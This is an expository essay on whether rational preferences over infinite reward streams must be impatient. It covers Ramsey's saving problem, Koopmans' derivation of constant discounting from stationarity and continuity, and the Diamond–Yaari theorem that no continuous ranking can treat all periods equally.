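# Must rational preferences over infinite reward streams be impatient?

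## What is an infinite reward stream, and what does it mean to be patient about it?

An infinite reward stream is an endless sequence of numbers, x = (x1, x2, x3, ...), in which each number gives the reward or utility of one period. A period may be a year in one life or the whole life of one generation. Economists use such streams to compare plans whose effects have no known end, such as a nation's saving or the use of a forest. Since 1960 they have proved a series of theorems showing that a preference which treats all periods alike must violate some other principle that looks harmless.

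Models use an infinite horizon even though nobody expects an economy to last for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives the usual reason. A planner who stops the calculation at year T must still decide how much to leave behind in case the world goes on. To value what is left, the planner has to consider what happens after T, so the calculation must extend beyond T.

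The demand to treat all periods alike comes from utilitarian moral philosophy. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick argued that a utilitarian must count the happiness of posterity as much as that of the living, except that our effects on posterity are less certain. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, quotes his reason from the 1907 edition: "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness".

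Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save, assuming that the community goes on for ever. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to "the weakness of the imagination", though he did introduce a discount rate for some calculations later in the paper. In his illustration without discounting, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it.

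### Rankings and the axioms on them

A ranking of streams is an "at least as good as" relation that is reflexive (every stream is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of streams, but not all rankings do. For example, one ranking counts x as at least as good as y exactly when x's reward is at least as high as y's in every period. It does not compare (1, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, ...), because the first has a higher reward in period one and the second has a higher reward in period two.

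A real-valued representation of a ranking is a function that gives each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams and equal numbers for equally good ones. Any ranking with such a representation is complete, because any two real numbers can be compared. The best-known example is the discounted sum, which multiplies the first reward by 1, the second by a discount factor between 0 and 1, the third by the factor squared, and so on, then adds the results. With a factor of 1/2, the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, and (2, 2, 2, ...) gets 4.

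Five axioms recur in the theorems.

| Axiom | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite anonymity | Swapping the rewards of two periods, and so of any finite number, leaves a stream equally good. | (5, 1, 0, 0, ...) ties with (1, 5, 0, 0, ...). |
| Strong Pareto | A stream that is higher in at least one period and lower in none is strictly better. | (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) beats (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). |
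| Weak Pareto | A stream that is higher in every period is strictly better, and one that is lower in no period is at least as good. | (2, 2, 2, ...) beats (1, 1, 1, ...); (2, 1, 1, ...) is at least as good as (1, 1, 1, ...). |
| Stationarity | If two streams share their first reward, deleting it and moving everything one period earlier does not change their order. | (7, 3, 0, 0, ...) and (7, 0, 4, 0, ...) stand in the same order as (3, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 4, 0, ...). |
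| Sup-norm continuity | Strict preferences survive small changes, where the size of a change is the largest change in any single period. | If x beats y, it still does after a small enough change to every reward in both. |

The finite anonymity axiom expresses patience. Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, so a theorem that needs only the weak version is more damaging. Under stationarity, if two streams are the same for the first t periods, the agent compares the rest as if period t + 1 were today. For a related reason, Ramsey insisted that any discount rate be constant. If the rate were higher for the first fifty years only, people in his day and people in 2000 would weigh enjoyments in 2000 against those in 2050 differently.

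### Why the plain sum works for a finite horizon and fails for an infinite one

Suppose there are T periods and streams are ranked by their undiscounted sum. This ranking is complete, and the sum is a real-valued function that represents it. Swapping two rewards leaves the sum unchanged, so finite anonymity holds. Raising one reward and lowering none raises the sum, so both Pareto axioms hold. Stationarity holds when the same rule ranks streams of length T − 1, because a shared first reward adds the same amount to both sums and deleting it preserves their order. Continuity holds because changing every reward by at most ε changes the sum by at most Tε. If x has a larger sum than y, changing each reward in both streams by less than the difference divided by 2T leaves x with the larger sum.

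So over a finite horizon, a perfectly patient agent satisfies everything in the table. But the bound Tε grows without limit as T does, which suggests there will be trouble over an infinite horizon.

The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both have infinite sums. Ordinary summation has only one positive infinite value, as Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite*, so it ranks the two streams as equal. This violates even weak Pareto, because the second stream is better in every period.

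The streams a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are harder to compare. Their sums are again both infinite. Their running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, ... and 0, 1, 1, 2, ..., so a is one unit ahead after every odd period and level after every even one. Finite anonymity does not rank them, because turning a into b takes infinitely many swaps. Stationarity and strong Pareto together rule out a tie, even though a tie seems natural for a patient agent. The stream b is a with a 0 placed in front. If a and b tie, then by stationarity they still tie after a 0 is placed in front of each, so b ties with (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). By transitivity, a also ties with that stream. But a is higher in the first period and equal in every other, so strong Pareto makes a strictly better, which is a contradiction. Assuming that b is better than a leads to the same contradiction. An agent that accepts both axioms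 must therefore either prefer a or leave the pair uncompared.

Because his totals would be infinite, Ramsey instead looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. If Bliss is 1, the stream (1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ...) falls short by 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, and (0, 1/2, 3/4, ...) falls short by 2. This method works only for streams that approach Bliss fast enough. It cannot rank (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) above (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, ...), because both shortfalls are infinite.

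Even where comparisons are easy, there may be no best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, which it attributes to David Gale, of a cake that neither spoils nor grows and is to be eaten over endless time by someone who benefits less from each further bite within a period. Evening out any unequal division improves it, but the only equal division among infinitely many periods gives each of them nothing, which is the worst plan of all. An agent can perhaps live with this because, as Christian Gollier replies in a remark reported by Greaves (2017) in *Discounting for Public Policy*, one can often tell that a change improves on the status quo even when there is no optimum. That reply is fair, but it does not help with a and b, where the comparison itself is in doubt.

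Discounting removes all these difficulties. With the factor 1/2, a is worth 4/3 and b is worth 2/3, and every stream of bounded rewards has a finite value. Ord thinks this technical convenience has led many people to adopt pure time preference too soon.

### Three meanings of impatience

The word "impatience" covers at least three things in this literature, and an agent can have one without the others.

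Impatience, in the narrowest sense and the one used from here on, means preferring that a given reward come earlier, all else equal. For example, an impatient agent prefers (1, 0, 0, ...) to (0, 1, 0, ...). Impatience in this sense is a property of how an agent ranks pairs of streams.

A formula that gives later periods falling weights produces a preference for earlier rewards, but an agent can have that preference without such weights. Suppose an agent compares two streams by their first reward, looks at the second only to break a tie, then at the third, and so on. This agent is as impatient as possible. No set of real-number weights describes its preferences, because no later reward, however large, makes up for the smallest loss today.

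When periods are weighted, the size of the weights matters a great deal. Lauwers reproduces a calculation for discount rates of 1.4 and 2.7 per cent per period. To be worth making, a one-dollar investment must return $4.02 in period 100 at the lower rate and $14.36 at the higher. For period 1,000, the figures are about $1.1 million and $372 billion.

An agent may also ignore the distant tail of a stream, which is called myopia. An agent is myopic if, whenever it strictly prefers one stream to another, it still does after any bounded improvement to the worse stream that begins late enough. For example, an agent that adds up the first hundred rewards with equal weight and disregards the rest is myopic, although it does not mind when a reward comes within those hundred periods. Conversely, an agent that ranks streams by the first reward plus the long-run average prefers a reward in period 1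 to the same reward in period 2, but it is not myopic, because a lasting improvement can reverse its choice however late it starts.

A discounted sum of bounded rewards combines all three, and Lauwers gives an example of the consequences. Generations who share a forest can cut lightly for ever, which gives the stream (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, ...). Or they can hold back for n periods at 0.1, cut at full capacity for n periods at 1, and leave nothing, so that every later reward is 0. With a discount factor β, and weights scaled to add up to 1, the constant stream is worth 0.25 and the felling plan is worth 0.1 + 0.9βⁿ − β²ⁿ. The felling plan's value reaches 0.3025 when βⁿ is 0.45. For β = 0.99, n = 79 comes very close to this, so the discounted sum ranks the felling plan above the constant stream even though it leaves nothing after period 158.

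A factor closer to 1 only makes n larger. This matters for Partha Dasgupta's reply to the theorems, which Greaves considers perhaps the most powerful reply for practical purposes. Dasgupta observes that if the mathematics does require some discounting, an arbitrarily small rate is enough. Greaves gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year as an illustration. In the forest example, such a rate would delay the end by something like 10¹⁰² years, which is as good as never for any actual policy. In principle, though, the agent still prefers a plan that ends in permanent ruin to one that could go on for ever.

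### Discounting for other reasons

Much everyday discounting has nothing to do with impatience. Pure time preference means giving a reward less weight only because it comes later, and not because it is less certain. Greaves separates it from the effect of growing wealth with a formula that economists call the Ramsey equation:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which a planner should discount future goods, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If δ = 0, η = 2 and g is 2 per cent, the planner has no time preference but still discounts goods at 4 per cent a year, because an extra loaf of bread benefits people less when they are richer. The entries in a reward stream are utilities, not goods, so they already account for this effect.

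Discounting for risk can also be confused with impatience. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change set δ at 0.1 per cent a year, but as Greaves notes, it did so to account for the chance that humanity does not survive. Sidgwick had allowed for uncertainty in the same way. Whether discounting for the risk that a stream ends counts as impatience is a separate question. The axioms in the table apply to streams that arrive with certainty.

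### A planner and a single agent

Most of the literature concerns a planner for whom each period is a generation. Different periods then contain different people, and impartiality requires finite anonymity, because curing a headache does as much good in one year as in another. Some economists resist this requirement even when the periods are generations. Greaves reports Kenneth Arrow's argument that morality permits people to favour those close to them, and his calculation that a zero rate of pure time preference could oblige the living to save over two thirds of their income. Critics reply that this concerns how much people are obliged to do, not which outcome is better.

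When all the periods belong to one agent, the mathematics is the same but the moral argument no longer applies, because an agent that neglects its own later rewards takes nothing from anyone else. One can still argue that prudence requires equal concern for every part of one's life, but Sidgwick thought that principle was open to challenge too. He argued that if the utilitarian has to explain why anyone should give up happiness for others, the egoist has to explain why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later.

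Another argument appeals to regret. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts future pleasures by 60 per cent a day but past ones not at all. On Monday he picks one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, knowing that by Wednesday he will wish he had chosen the two. This is an argument against discounting only the future. An agent that kept the same weights over time, with later dates always counting for less, would avoid the regret, but it would oddly count past pleasures for more than present ones.

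A single agent, then is at most permitted to treat periods equally. Ramsey may have distinguished between the individual and society in this way. In an earlier talk to a private Cambridge society, he described himself as discounting the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk gave Ramsey's personal discount rate and the 1928 paper gave the public one.

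The theorems therefore have different implications for a planner and a single agent. Koopmans derived the discounted sum from a handful of axioms that include stationarity and continuity, and Diamond proved that no complete ranking can satisfy continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity together. For a planner, results like these mean that a moral duty conflicts with other principles. For a single agent, they suggest that patience may not be rationally permitted at all. An agent that wants to stay patient therefore has to decide which axiom to give up. It also needs to know whether any coherent preference without that axiom can compare enough streams to guide a choice.

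## How did Koopmans derive discounting from stationarity and continuity?

Tjalling Koopmans, an economist at Yale, looked for an explanation of discounting in the structure of preference itself. Economists have often defended discounting as a matter of taste, on the grounds that people simply happen to be impatient. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* points out that this does not explain why economists attribute a discount factor to everybody, when tastes in toothpaste vary immensely. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had found axioms on preferences over lotteries under which an agent maximises expected utility. Koopmans similarly looked for axioms on preferences over infinite streams that lead to discounting.

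### The five postulates of 1960

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, assumed that the ranking has a real-valued representation U and placed five conditions on it.

1. **Continuity.** A small enough change to a stream changes its value only slightly.
2. **Sensitivity.** Some change to the first period alone changes the value of a stream. This excludes an agent that looks only at the long-run average.
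3. **Non-complementarity.** The agent's preference between two first rewards does not depend on what follows them, and its preference between two continuations does not depend on the first reward.
4. **Stationarity.** As before, dropping a shared first reward does not change the order of two streams.
5. **Boundedness.** There is a best stream and a worst stream.

Stationarity has the most visible effect on behaviour. Suppose an agent receives 1 in every period and prefers an extra X in period 1 to an extra Y in period 2. If we add another period with a reward of 1 to the start of both streams, both extras arrive one period later, and stationarity requires the agent to still prefer X. In the usual example, repeating this step shows that an agent who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

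None of the five postulates refers to a preference for early rewards, but Koopmans showed that they imply impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs", where "program" is his word for a stream. The five postulates do not imply impatience for every stream or yield a discounted sum, so his result is weaker than the one people often credit him with.

### Today's reward and one number for the rest

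The postulates do give the value of a stream a simple structure. By non-complementarity, an agent can score the first reward without knowing the continuation, and score the continuation without knowing the first reward. By stationarity, it ranks continuations exactly as it ranks whole streams, so U can score both. This gives the recursive form

U(x1, x2, x3, ...) = V(u(x1), U(x2, x3, ...))

Here u scores a single reward, and V combines that score with the value of everything that follows. V rises when either input rises.

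The discounted sum is the special case V = u(x1) + αU(x2, x3, ...), with a constant factor α. Other cases exist. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let

U(x1, x2, ...) = x1 + ¼(1 + x1) · U(x2, x3, ...)

This agent satisfies all five postulates, but it has no single discount factor, because it multiplies the value of the future by 1/4 after a reward of 0 and by 1/2 after a reward of 1. Beals and Koopmans studied rules of this kind in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology* (1967). They defined a discount factor α(x) for each constant stream (x, x, x, ...) as the rate at which V rises with the value of the future. Under their smoothness assumptions, α(x) can vary with x but always lies strictly between 0 and 1.

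The recursive form also shows where impatience comes from. Take two rewards a > b, and suppose more is always better. Let v be the value of the repeating stream (b, a, b, a, ...), and let G(U) be the value of a stream that starts with b, a and continues with a stream worth U. After its first b, a, the repeating stream continues as the same stream, which is worth v, so G(v) = v.

No other value has this property. Suppose that G(U*) = U* for some U* above v, and that we gradually raise both rewards towards the best possible reward in every repetition of the pair. By continuity, the value of the repeating stream rises without a jump from v to the highest possible value, so at some point it equals U*. At that point, the raised pair followed by a stream worth U* is worth U*. But the original pair followed by the same stream is also worth U*, which is a contradiction because the raised pair has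 to be better. Lowering the rewards rules out any U* below v in the same way.

Since G is continuous and cannot go above the highest possible value, G(U) is less than U for every U above v. So putting b, a at the front of a stream moves its value towards v. By the same reasoning, putting a, b at the front moves it towards w, the value of (a, b, a, b, ...). And w is greater than v, by the previous section's argument about (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

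If a continuation is worth between v and w, opening with a, b moves the value up towards w, or leaves it at w, while opening with b, a moves it down towards v, or leaves it at v. The agent therefore prefers the larger reward first. If the continuation is worth more than w or less than v, both openings move the value in the same direction, so this argument does not settle which is better. This helps explain why Koopmans claimed impatience only for some classes of streams.

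### Time perspective

In *Stationary Utility and Time Perspective*, a follow-up paper dated 1962 and published in a journal in 1964, Diamond, Koopmans and Williamson approached the same phenomenon through differences in value. Suppose one stream is worth 10 and another 8, and the same reward is added at the start of both. By stationarity their order stays the same, but the streams now have a period in common, so it seems natural that the gap between their values should shrink. In a discounted sum with a factor of 0.9, it shrinks from 2 to 1.8. The three economists called this property time perspective.

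For a general ranking, the size of the gap in U between two streams depends on the scale used for U, because any order-preserving rescaling represents the same preference. The claim is therefore that, on some scale, postponing both streams never widens the gap between them.

HET Website uses time perspective to explain impatience. The streams (3, 3, 3, ...) and (2, 3, 3, ...) differ by one unit in period 1. If both are postponed by one period, they differ by one unit in period 2 instead. If postponement also shrinks the gap between their values, a unit in period 2 must count for less than one in period 1. This explanation is helpful, but it treats the difference between the two streams' values as the value of the difference between the streams. That is correct when a stream's value is a sum over periods, but a general recursive rule need not be a sum.

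### The theorem of 1972

To get a sum, Koopmans needed a stronger condition than non-complementarity. His 1972 theorem covers complete rankings of all bounded streams. As Lauwers presents it, the theorem keeps continuity, sensitivity and stationarity, and adds monotonicity, which means that a stream is at least as good as another if it is lower in no period. It also requires independence, which means that the agent's rankings of first rewards, of pairs of first and second rewards, and of continuations do not depend on the rest of the stream.

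The condition on pairs is new, and the agent with the variable discount factor violates it. That agent is indifferent between (0.2, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0.8, 0, 0, ...), since both are worth 0.2. If every reward from period 3 on is changed to 1, the streams are worth 0.35 and 0.425, so the agent prefers the second.

The theorem states that any ranking which satisfies the five axioms has the representation

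D(x) = (1 − α) Σ α^(t−1) u(x_t), with α strictly between 0 and 1

where the sum runs over all periods t = 1, 2, 3, ... and u is continuous and never decreasing. The factor (1 − α) makes the weights add up to 1, so that a constant stream is worth the utility of its level. The proof has three main steps.

**Independence gives a sum.** We first compare only streams that are identical after some period T. If the agent would accept a certain gain in period 2 as exact compensation for a certain loss in period 1, then by independence this exchange stays fair whatever happens in the other periods. By stationarity, the same exchange is also fair between periods 2 and 3, between periods 3 and 4, and so on. We can therefore use such exchanges to mark off steps of equal worth in every period. Counting the steps gives each stream a total of the form f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fT(xT). General theorems by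 Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman make this argument rigorous.

**Stationarity makes the weights geometric.** If the first reward is fixed, the agent ranks the later rewards by f2(x2) + f3(x3) + .... If those rewards all move one period earlier, it ranks them by f1(x2) + f2(x3) + .... Stationarity requires both sums to produce the same order, which sums of this kind can do only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So f2 is α times f1 for some positive α, f3 is α times f2, and so on. If u stands for f1, the weights on u are 1, α, α², .... For example, if a unit of utility in period 1 is worth 1.25 units in period 2, then α is 0.8, and the same unit is worth 1.5625 units in period 3.

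Nothing so far prevents α from being 1, which would be perfect patience, or even greater than 1.

**Continuity keeps α below 1.** Suppose that α is at least 1 and, for simplicity, that u(x) = x. Compare a gain of one unit in the first period, (1, 0, 0, ...), with a tiny gain in every period, (ε, ε, ε, ...). If the tiny gain lasts for only T periods, it is worth ε(1 + α + ... + α^(T−1)), which is at least Tε. With ε = 0.001, a gain that lasts 1,001 periods is better than the single unit. By monotonicity, a gain that lasts for ever is at least as good as one that stops, so (ε, ε, ε, ...) is better than (1, 0, 0, ...) however small ε is.

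But the agent prefers (1, 0, 0, ...) to (0, 0, 0, ...). Continuity here measures a change by its largest effect in any single period, so replacing every 0 in the second stream with ε is a change of size ε. The agent must therefore still prefer (1, 0, 0, ...) when ε is small enough, which contradicts the result just reached. If α is below 1, there is no contradiction, because the endless gain adds up to only ε/(1 − α), which is less than 1 whenever ε is less than 1 − α.

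When α is below 1, the formula extends to all bounded streams. By monotonicity, the value of a bounded stream lies between the values of two streams that match it through period T and are constant afterward. The difference between those two values shrinks to zero as T grows.

### Which axiom does the work?

Continuity and stationarity have different roles in the proof. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the first 1,000 periods and lets the weights fall by 1 per cent a period after that. The weights add up to 1,099, so changing every reward by at most ε changes the weighted total by at most 1,099ε. This agent does not care whether a reward comes in period 1 or period 2. It satisfies continuity, sensitivity, independence and monotonicity, and violates only stationarity.

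Continuity rules out giving every period equal weight. If the weights of an additive rule had an infinite sum, a gain of ε in every period would beat one unit today, however small ε is, which would violate continuity. So the weights must fall somewhere, and stationarity then requires them to fall by the same proportion from each period to the next. An agent that wants to treat all periods equally therefore gains little by giving up stationarity alone.

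Continuity is therefore more than a technical convenience, and Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, credit Koopmans with first noticing that it hides an assumption about myopia. The ethical case for continuity is that without it a planner could ruin one generation to secure tiny gains for all later ones. An undiscounted comparison of running totals does register the loss to a single generation, since it ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 0, 0, ...), but it lets endless small gains outweigh that loss, which continuity forbids. HET Website makes the same ethical case but, not quite correctly, attributes the protection to sensitivity and suggests that a rule without time preference must violate sensitivity somehow. A patient agent can reply that if each later generation gains ε, a jump at ε = 0 is to be expected, because the total gain is infinite for every positive ε and zero only at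 zero. What continuity requires also depends on how distance between streams is measured.

### The theorem does not choose a rate

The five axioms require α to lie between 0 and 1 but allow any value in that range, including values extremely close to 1. For a given α, the agent prefers an endless gain of ε to one unit today whenever ε is greater than 1 − α. If α = 0.999999, the agent prefers any endless gain above one millionth of a unit. The theorem requires that some endless gain be too small to outweigh one unit today, but it does not set the threshold.

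The two discount rates compared in the previous section, 1.4 and 2.7 per cent, both satisfy every axiom, yet a dollar invested now must return $16.13 in year 200 at the first rate and $206.11 at the second. John Ferejohn and Talbot Page, whom Lauwers quotes, concluded in 1978 that the search for a fair rate of discount was "a vain one". They proposed looking for broader principles of fairness and using them to limit what a discounting procedure may recommend.

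### A cleaner set of axioms

In *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) set out to repair technical flaws in Koopmans' own analysis. Koopmans never stated exactly which streams the agent ranks. If it ranks all of them, his axioms force u to be bounded, which he had not foreseen. The discounted sum must be finite for every stream, and an unbounded u would make it infinite for some. For example, if α is 1/2 and the utilities are 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., each period adds exactly 1 to the sum, so the total is infinite.

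Bleichrodt and colleagues allow any collection of streams that includes all those which eventually become constant. They keep stationarity and require that the first period matter. Independence shrinks to one condition, that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what follows. They also need continuity only for streams that become constant after a fixed date, where the mathematics is finite-dimensional. Two further axioms replace the rest of Koopmans' continuity:

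- **Constant-equivalence.** For every stream in the collection, some constant stream is equally good.
- **Tail robustness.** If a stream is better than a constant stream, it remains better when its rewards after some sufficiently late date are replaced by that constant, and similarly if it is worse.

An agent satisfies all of these conditions if and only if it maximises a discounted sum with a continuous, non-constant u. Monotonicity follows from the other axioms, and the agent's preferences determine α uniquely.

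This version makes it easier to see that a patient agent has to reject constant-equivalence. If an agent weighs all periods equally, no constant stream is exactly as good as (1, 0, 0, ...). The constant stream of zeros is worse, and every positive constant stream is better, because enough small gains add up to more than 1. It is easier to judge whether violating constant-equivalence is irrational than whether a preference should be continuous in the sup norm. Most everyday preferences seem to satisfy constant-equivalence, since people can often name a steady income that they would accept in place of a varying one. But it is hard to see why an agent must be able to do this in every case.

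### Is stationarity a demand of rationality?

In a 2015 paper, the economist Yoram Halevy distinguished three properties of preferences over time. People often defend stationarity by pointing to agents that make plans and then abandon them, which conflates these properties.

An agent's preferences at a given moment are stationary if delaying two options equally does not change their order. Time consistency means that if the agent prefers today to take a certain option later, it still prefers that option when the time comes. Time invariance means that the agent's preferences depend on how far away rewards are, not on the calendar date, so it chooses between an apple now and two tomorrow the same way every day.

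An agent can be time-consistent without being stationary. Suppose it gives 1 January a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 1/3, and never changes these weights. On 1 January, it prefers one apple that day to two apples on 2 January. But it also prefers two apples on 3 January to one on 2 January, and when 2 January comes, it waits for the two apples. This agent carries out all its plans, so nobody can exploit it by offering to reverse a decision. But it is neither stationary nor time-invariant, because it treats 1 January as special.

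Conversely, an agent can apply a single discount rate to the whole future at any given moment, which makes it stationary, but raise that rate each year. It will then abandon some of its plans.

Stationarity follows if an agent's preferences are both time-consistent and time-invariant. Suppose that today the agent prefers two apples in 31 days to one apple in 30 days. If it is time-consistent, it will still prefer to wait for the second apple when day 30 arrives. If it is also time-invariant, it would make the same choice now between one apple today and two tomorrow. So the case for requiring stationarity is as strong as the case for requiring both time consistency and time invariance.

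The case for time consistency is good, since an agent without it works against its own plans. The case for time invariance is weaker, because a person who ages, or whose circumstances change predictably, may have reason to weigh next year differently at 30 and at 80. But an agent that refuses to discount because dates don't matter in themselves can't easily object to time invariance, which expresses much the same idea. This is another reason why dropping stationarity is an awkward way for a patient agent to avoid Koopmans's conclusion.

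Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans' model, because violations of it led economists to develop hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with distance from the present. These violations are evidence against the discounted sum as a description of human choice, but they do not show that a rational agent may violate stationarity, since people can make mistakes when they choose.

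### Is independence any better?

The case for independence is weaker. According to Lauwers, Koopmans said that it could not count as realistic and used it to make the investigation easier. An agent that cares about the shape of its life will violate it. Such an agent might prefer (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) to (1, 0, 1, 1, ...), because the second stream interrupts a good life, and still prefer (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) to (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), where an early reward interrupts nothing. Independence forbids this combination of preferences, but the agent has not obviously made a mistake.

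Economists also have practical reasons to weaken it. Becker and Boyd observe that with a constant discount factor, a consumer who faces a fixed interest rate tries to save or borrow without limit, unless the interest rate happens to equal the rate of impatience. If households have different discount factors, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital, and the others spend their wages servicing debt. Recursive rules avoid these results by letting impatience vary with consumption, and they remain time-consistent.

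But giving up independence does not by itself restore patience. The 1960 theorem used only the weaker non-complementarity condition and still implied impatience, and the variable discount factors of Beals and Koopmans never reach 1. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* singles out one of Koopmans' separability conditions to give the future more protection, but this also changes how the rule treats the present.

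Epstein (1983) extended the stationarity approach to lotteries over streams and obtained stronger results on the presence of impatience than the theory without risk does. Traeger (2012) argues the opposite, that rational choice under uncertainty eliminates pure time preference, and says that he reaches this conclusion without ethical axioms. Their assumptions about risk differ, so whether rationality requires impatience depends partly on which assumptions one accepts.

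### What Koopmans concluded

Koopmans did not regard his theorem as a moral defence of discounting. In a 1965 paper on economic growth, he admitted to "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. He could not simply act on this preference because, as he wrote in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, no utility function of all consumption paths combines neutrality about timing with the other reasonable postulates. So he followed Ramsey and restricted the comparison to paths that approach the highest level of consumption per head that the economy can sustain.

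This worked only when he compared welfare per head. If the population grows for ever and each generation's welfare counts in proportion to its size, an optimal path exists only if the planner discounts. Koopmans took this to suggest that the open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". Unlike the obstacle in his axiomatic theorem, this one depends on what the economy can produce as well as on how the planner ranks streams.

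Sources disagree about whose preferences Koopmans had in mind. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) call the claim that failing to discount leads to logical inconsistency the "strong argument". Kenneth Arrow attributed this argument to Koopmans, but they believe Koopmans meant it to apply only to a single consumer, not to someone choosing on behalf of society. Koopmans's 1965 paper complicates this reading because it uses his result to explain why a planner with neutral ethics runs into difficulty.

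In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) argued that nobody should settle on discounting or reject it entirely in advance, because most people want to know what a rule would require them to do before they adopt it. In a simple growth model, discounting denies distant generations permanently higher consumption, which would require the present generation to consume much less. Koopmans called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

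He then described a case in which discounting does more harm. Suppose human life depends on a resource that people cannot replace or fully recycle. Without discounting, the best plan gives the same amount to everyone who lives before the resource runs out. With discounting, earlier people consume more, the resource runs out sooner, and some people who would have lived under the equal plan never exist.

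## Why can no continuous ranking treat all periods equally?

The economist Peter Diamond showed that a patient agent cannot avoid Koopmans' conclusion just by giving up stationarity. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) studies streams whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and HET Website describes his work as an attempt to redo Koopmans' analysis without the stationarity axiom. A theorem in the paper, which Diamond credited to Menahem Yaari and which is now usually called the Diamond–Yaari theorem, states that no complete ranking of these streams satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and sup-norm continuity.

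The theorem also does not assume independence or that an agent adds up rewards. Apart from equal treatment and strong Pareto, its only substantial premise is continuity, so a patient agent needs to know what continuity involves.

A ranking is continuous if strict preferences survive small changes to the streams, so continuity depends on which streams count as close to each other. A topology specifies this. With finitely many periods, all the usual ways of measuring distance lead to the same topology, so economists can assume continuity without saying which topology they mean. With infinitely many periods, they can lead to different topologies, and Diamond worked with two of these.

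### A proof from one late reward

In the product topology, two streams are close if their rewards nearly agree in many early periods, whatever happens afterwards. This topology allows a very short proof.

Let e(n) be the stream with one unit in period n and nothing in any other period, so e(3) is (0, 0, 1, 0, ...). The stream e(1,000) agrees with the zero stream (0, 0, 0, ...) for the first 999 periods, and as n grows, e(n) comes as close to the zero stream as we like.

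Let e(n) be the stream with a reward of 1 in period n and 0 in every other period. By finite anonymity, e(n) ties with e(1) for every n. By strong Pareto, e(1) ranks above the zero stream. By continuity, e(1) must also rank above every stream close enough to the zero stream, including e(n) for large n. This contradicts the tie between e(n) and e(1).

The proof is correct, but it should not worry a patient agent much. If the agent prefers e(1), a unit today, to the zero stream and the ranking is continuous in this sense, the agent must also prefer a unit today to a unit at any sufficiently distant date. The choice of topology therefore introduces impatience even without the anonymity assumption.

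### A proof that measures every period alike

The sup norm measures the distance between two streams by the largest difference in any single period. The distance between e(n) and the zero stream is therefore 1 however large n is, and the short proof fails. The sup norm also has no built-in bias towards the present, because reordering the periods of two streams in the same way leaves their distance unchanged. The theorem still holds, but its proof needs a cleverer stream:

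x = (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1, ...)

Let x be a stream of blocks that each climb from 0 to 1. The first block climbs in one step of 1, the second in steps of 1/2, the third in steps of 1/4, and so on. Let x* be the same stream with the first 0 replaced by 1. By strong Pareto, x* ranks above x.

Now we rearrange x in two steps. First, we swap the 1 at the end of the block (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1) with the 0 in period 1. Then we move the 0 now at the end of the block to its front, shifting the other entries one place to the right. The block becomes (0, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4).

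| Stream | Period 1 | Period 2 | Periods 3–5 | Periods 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 |
| x rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| x* | 1 | 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 |

The rearrangement moves only finitely many rewards, so by finite anonymity the new stream ties with x. It differs from x* only in periods 7 to 10, by 1/4 in each. If we use a later block with steps of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 1/1,024 in any period. So we can bring rearrangements of x as close to x* as we like. Since x* beats x, continuity requires every stream close enough to x* to beat x too. But the rearrangements all tie with x, which is a contradiction.

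The extra unit in period 1 comes from losses in other periods. In the block with steps of 1/4, four rewards fall by 1/4 each. In the block with steps of 1/1,024, 1,024 rewards fall by 1/1,024 each. The losses always add up to exactly one unit, but a later block spreads them over more periods, and the sup norm measures only the largest loss in a single period.

Neither proof uses completeness, so an agent that does not rank some pairs of streams still cannot satisfy the other three axioms together. Giving up completeness therefore helps only if the agent also gives up continuity.

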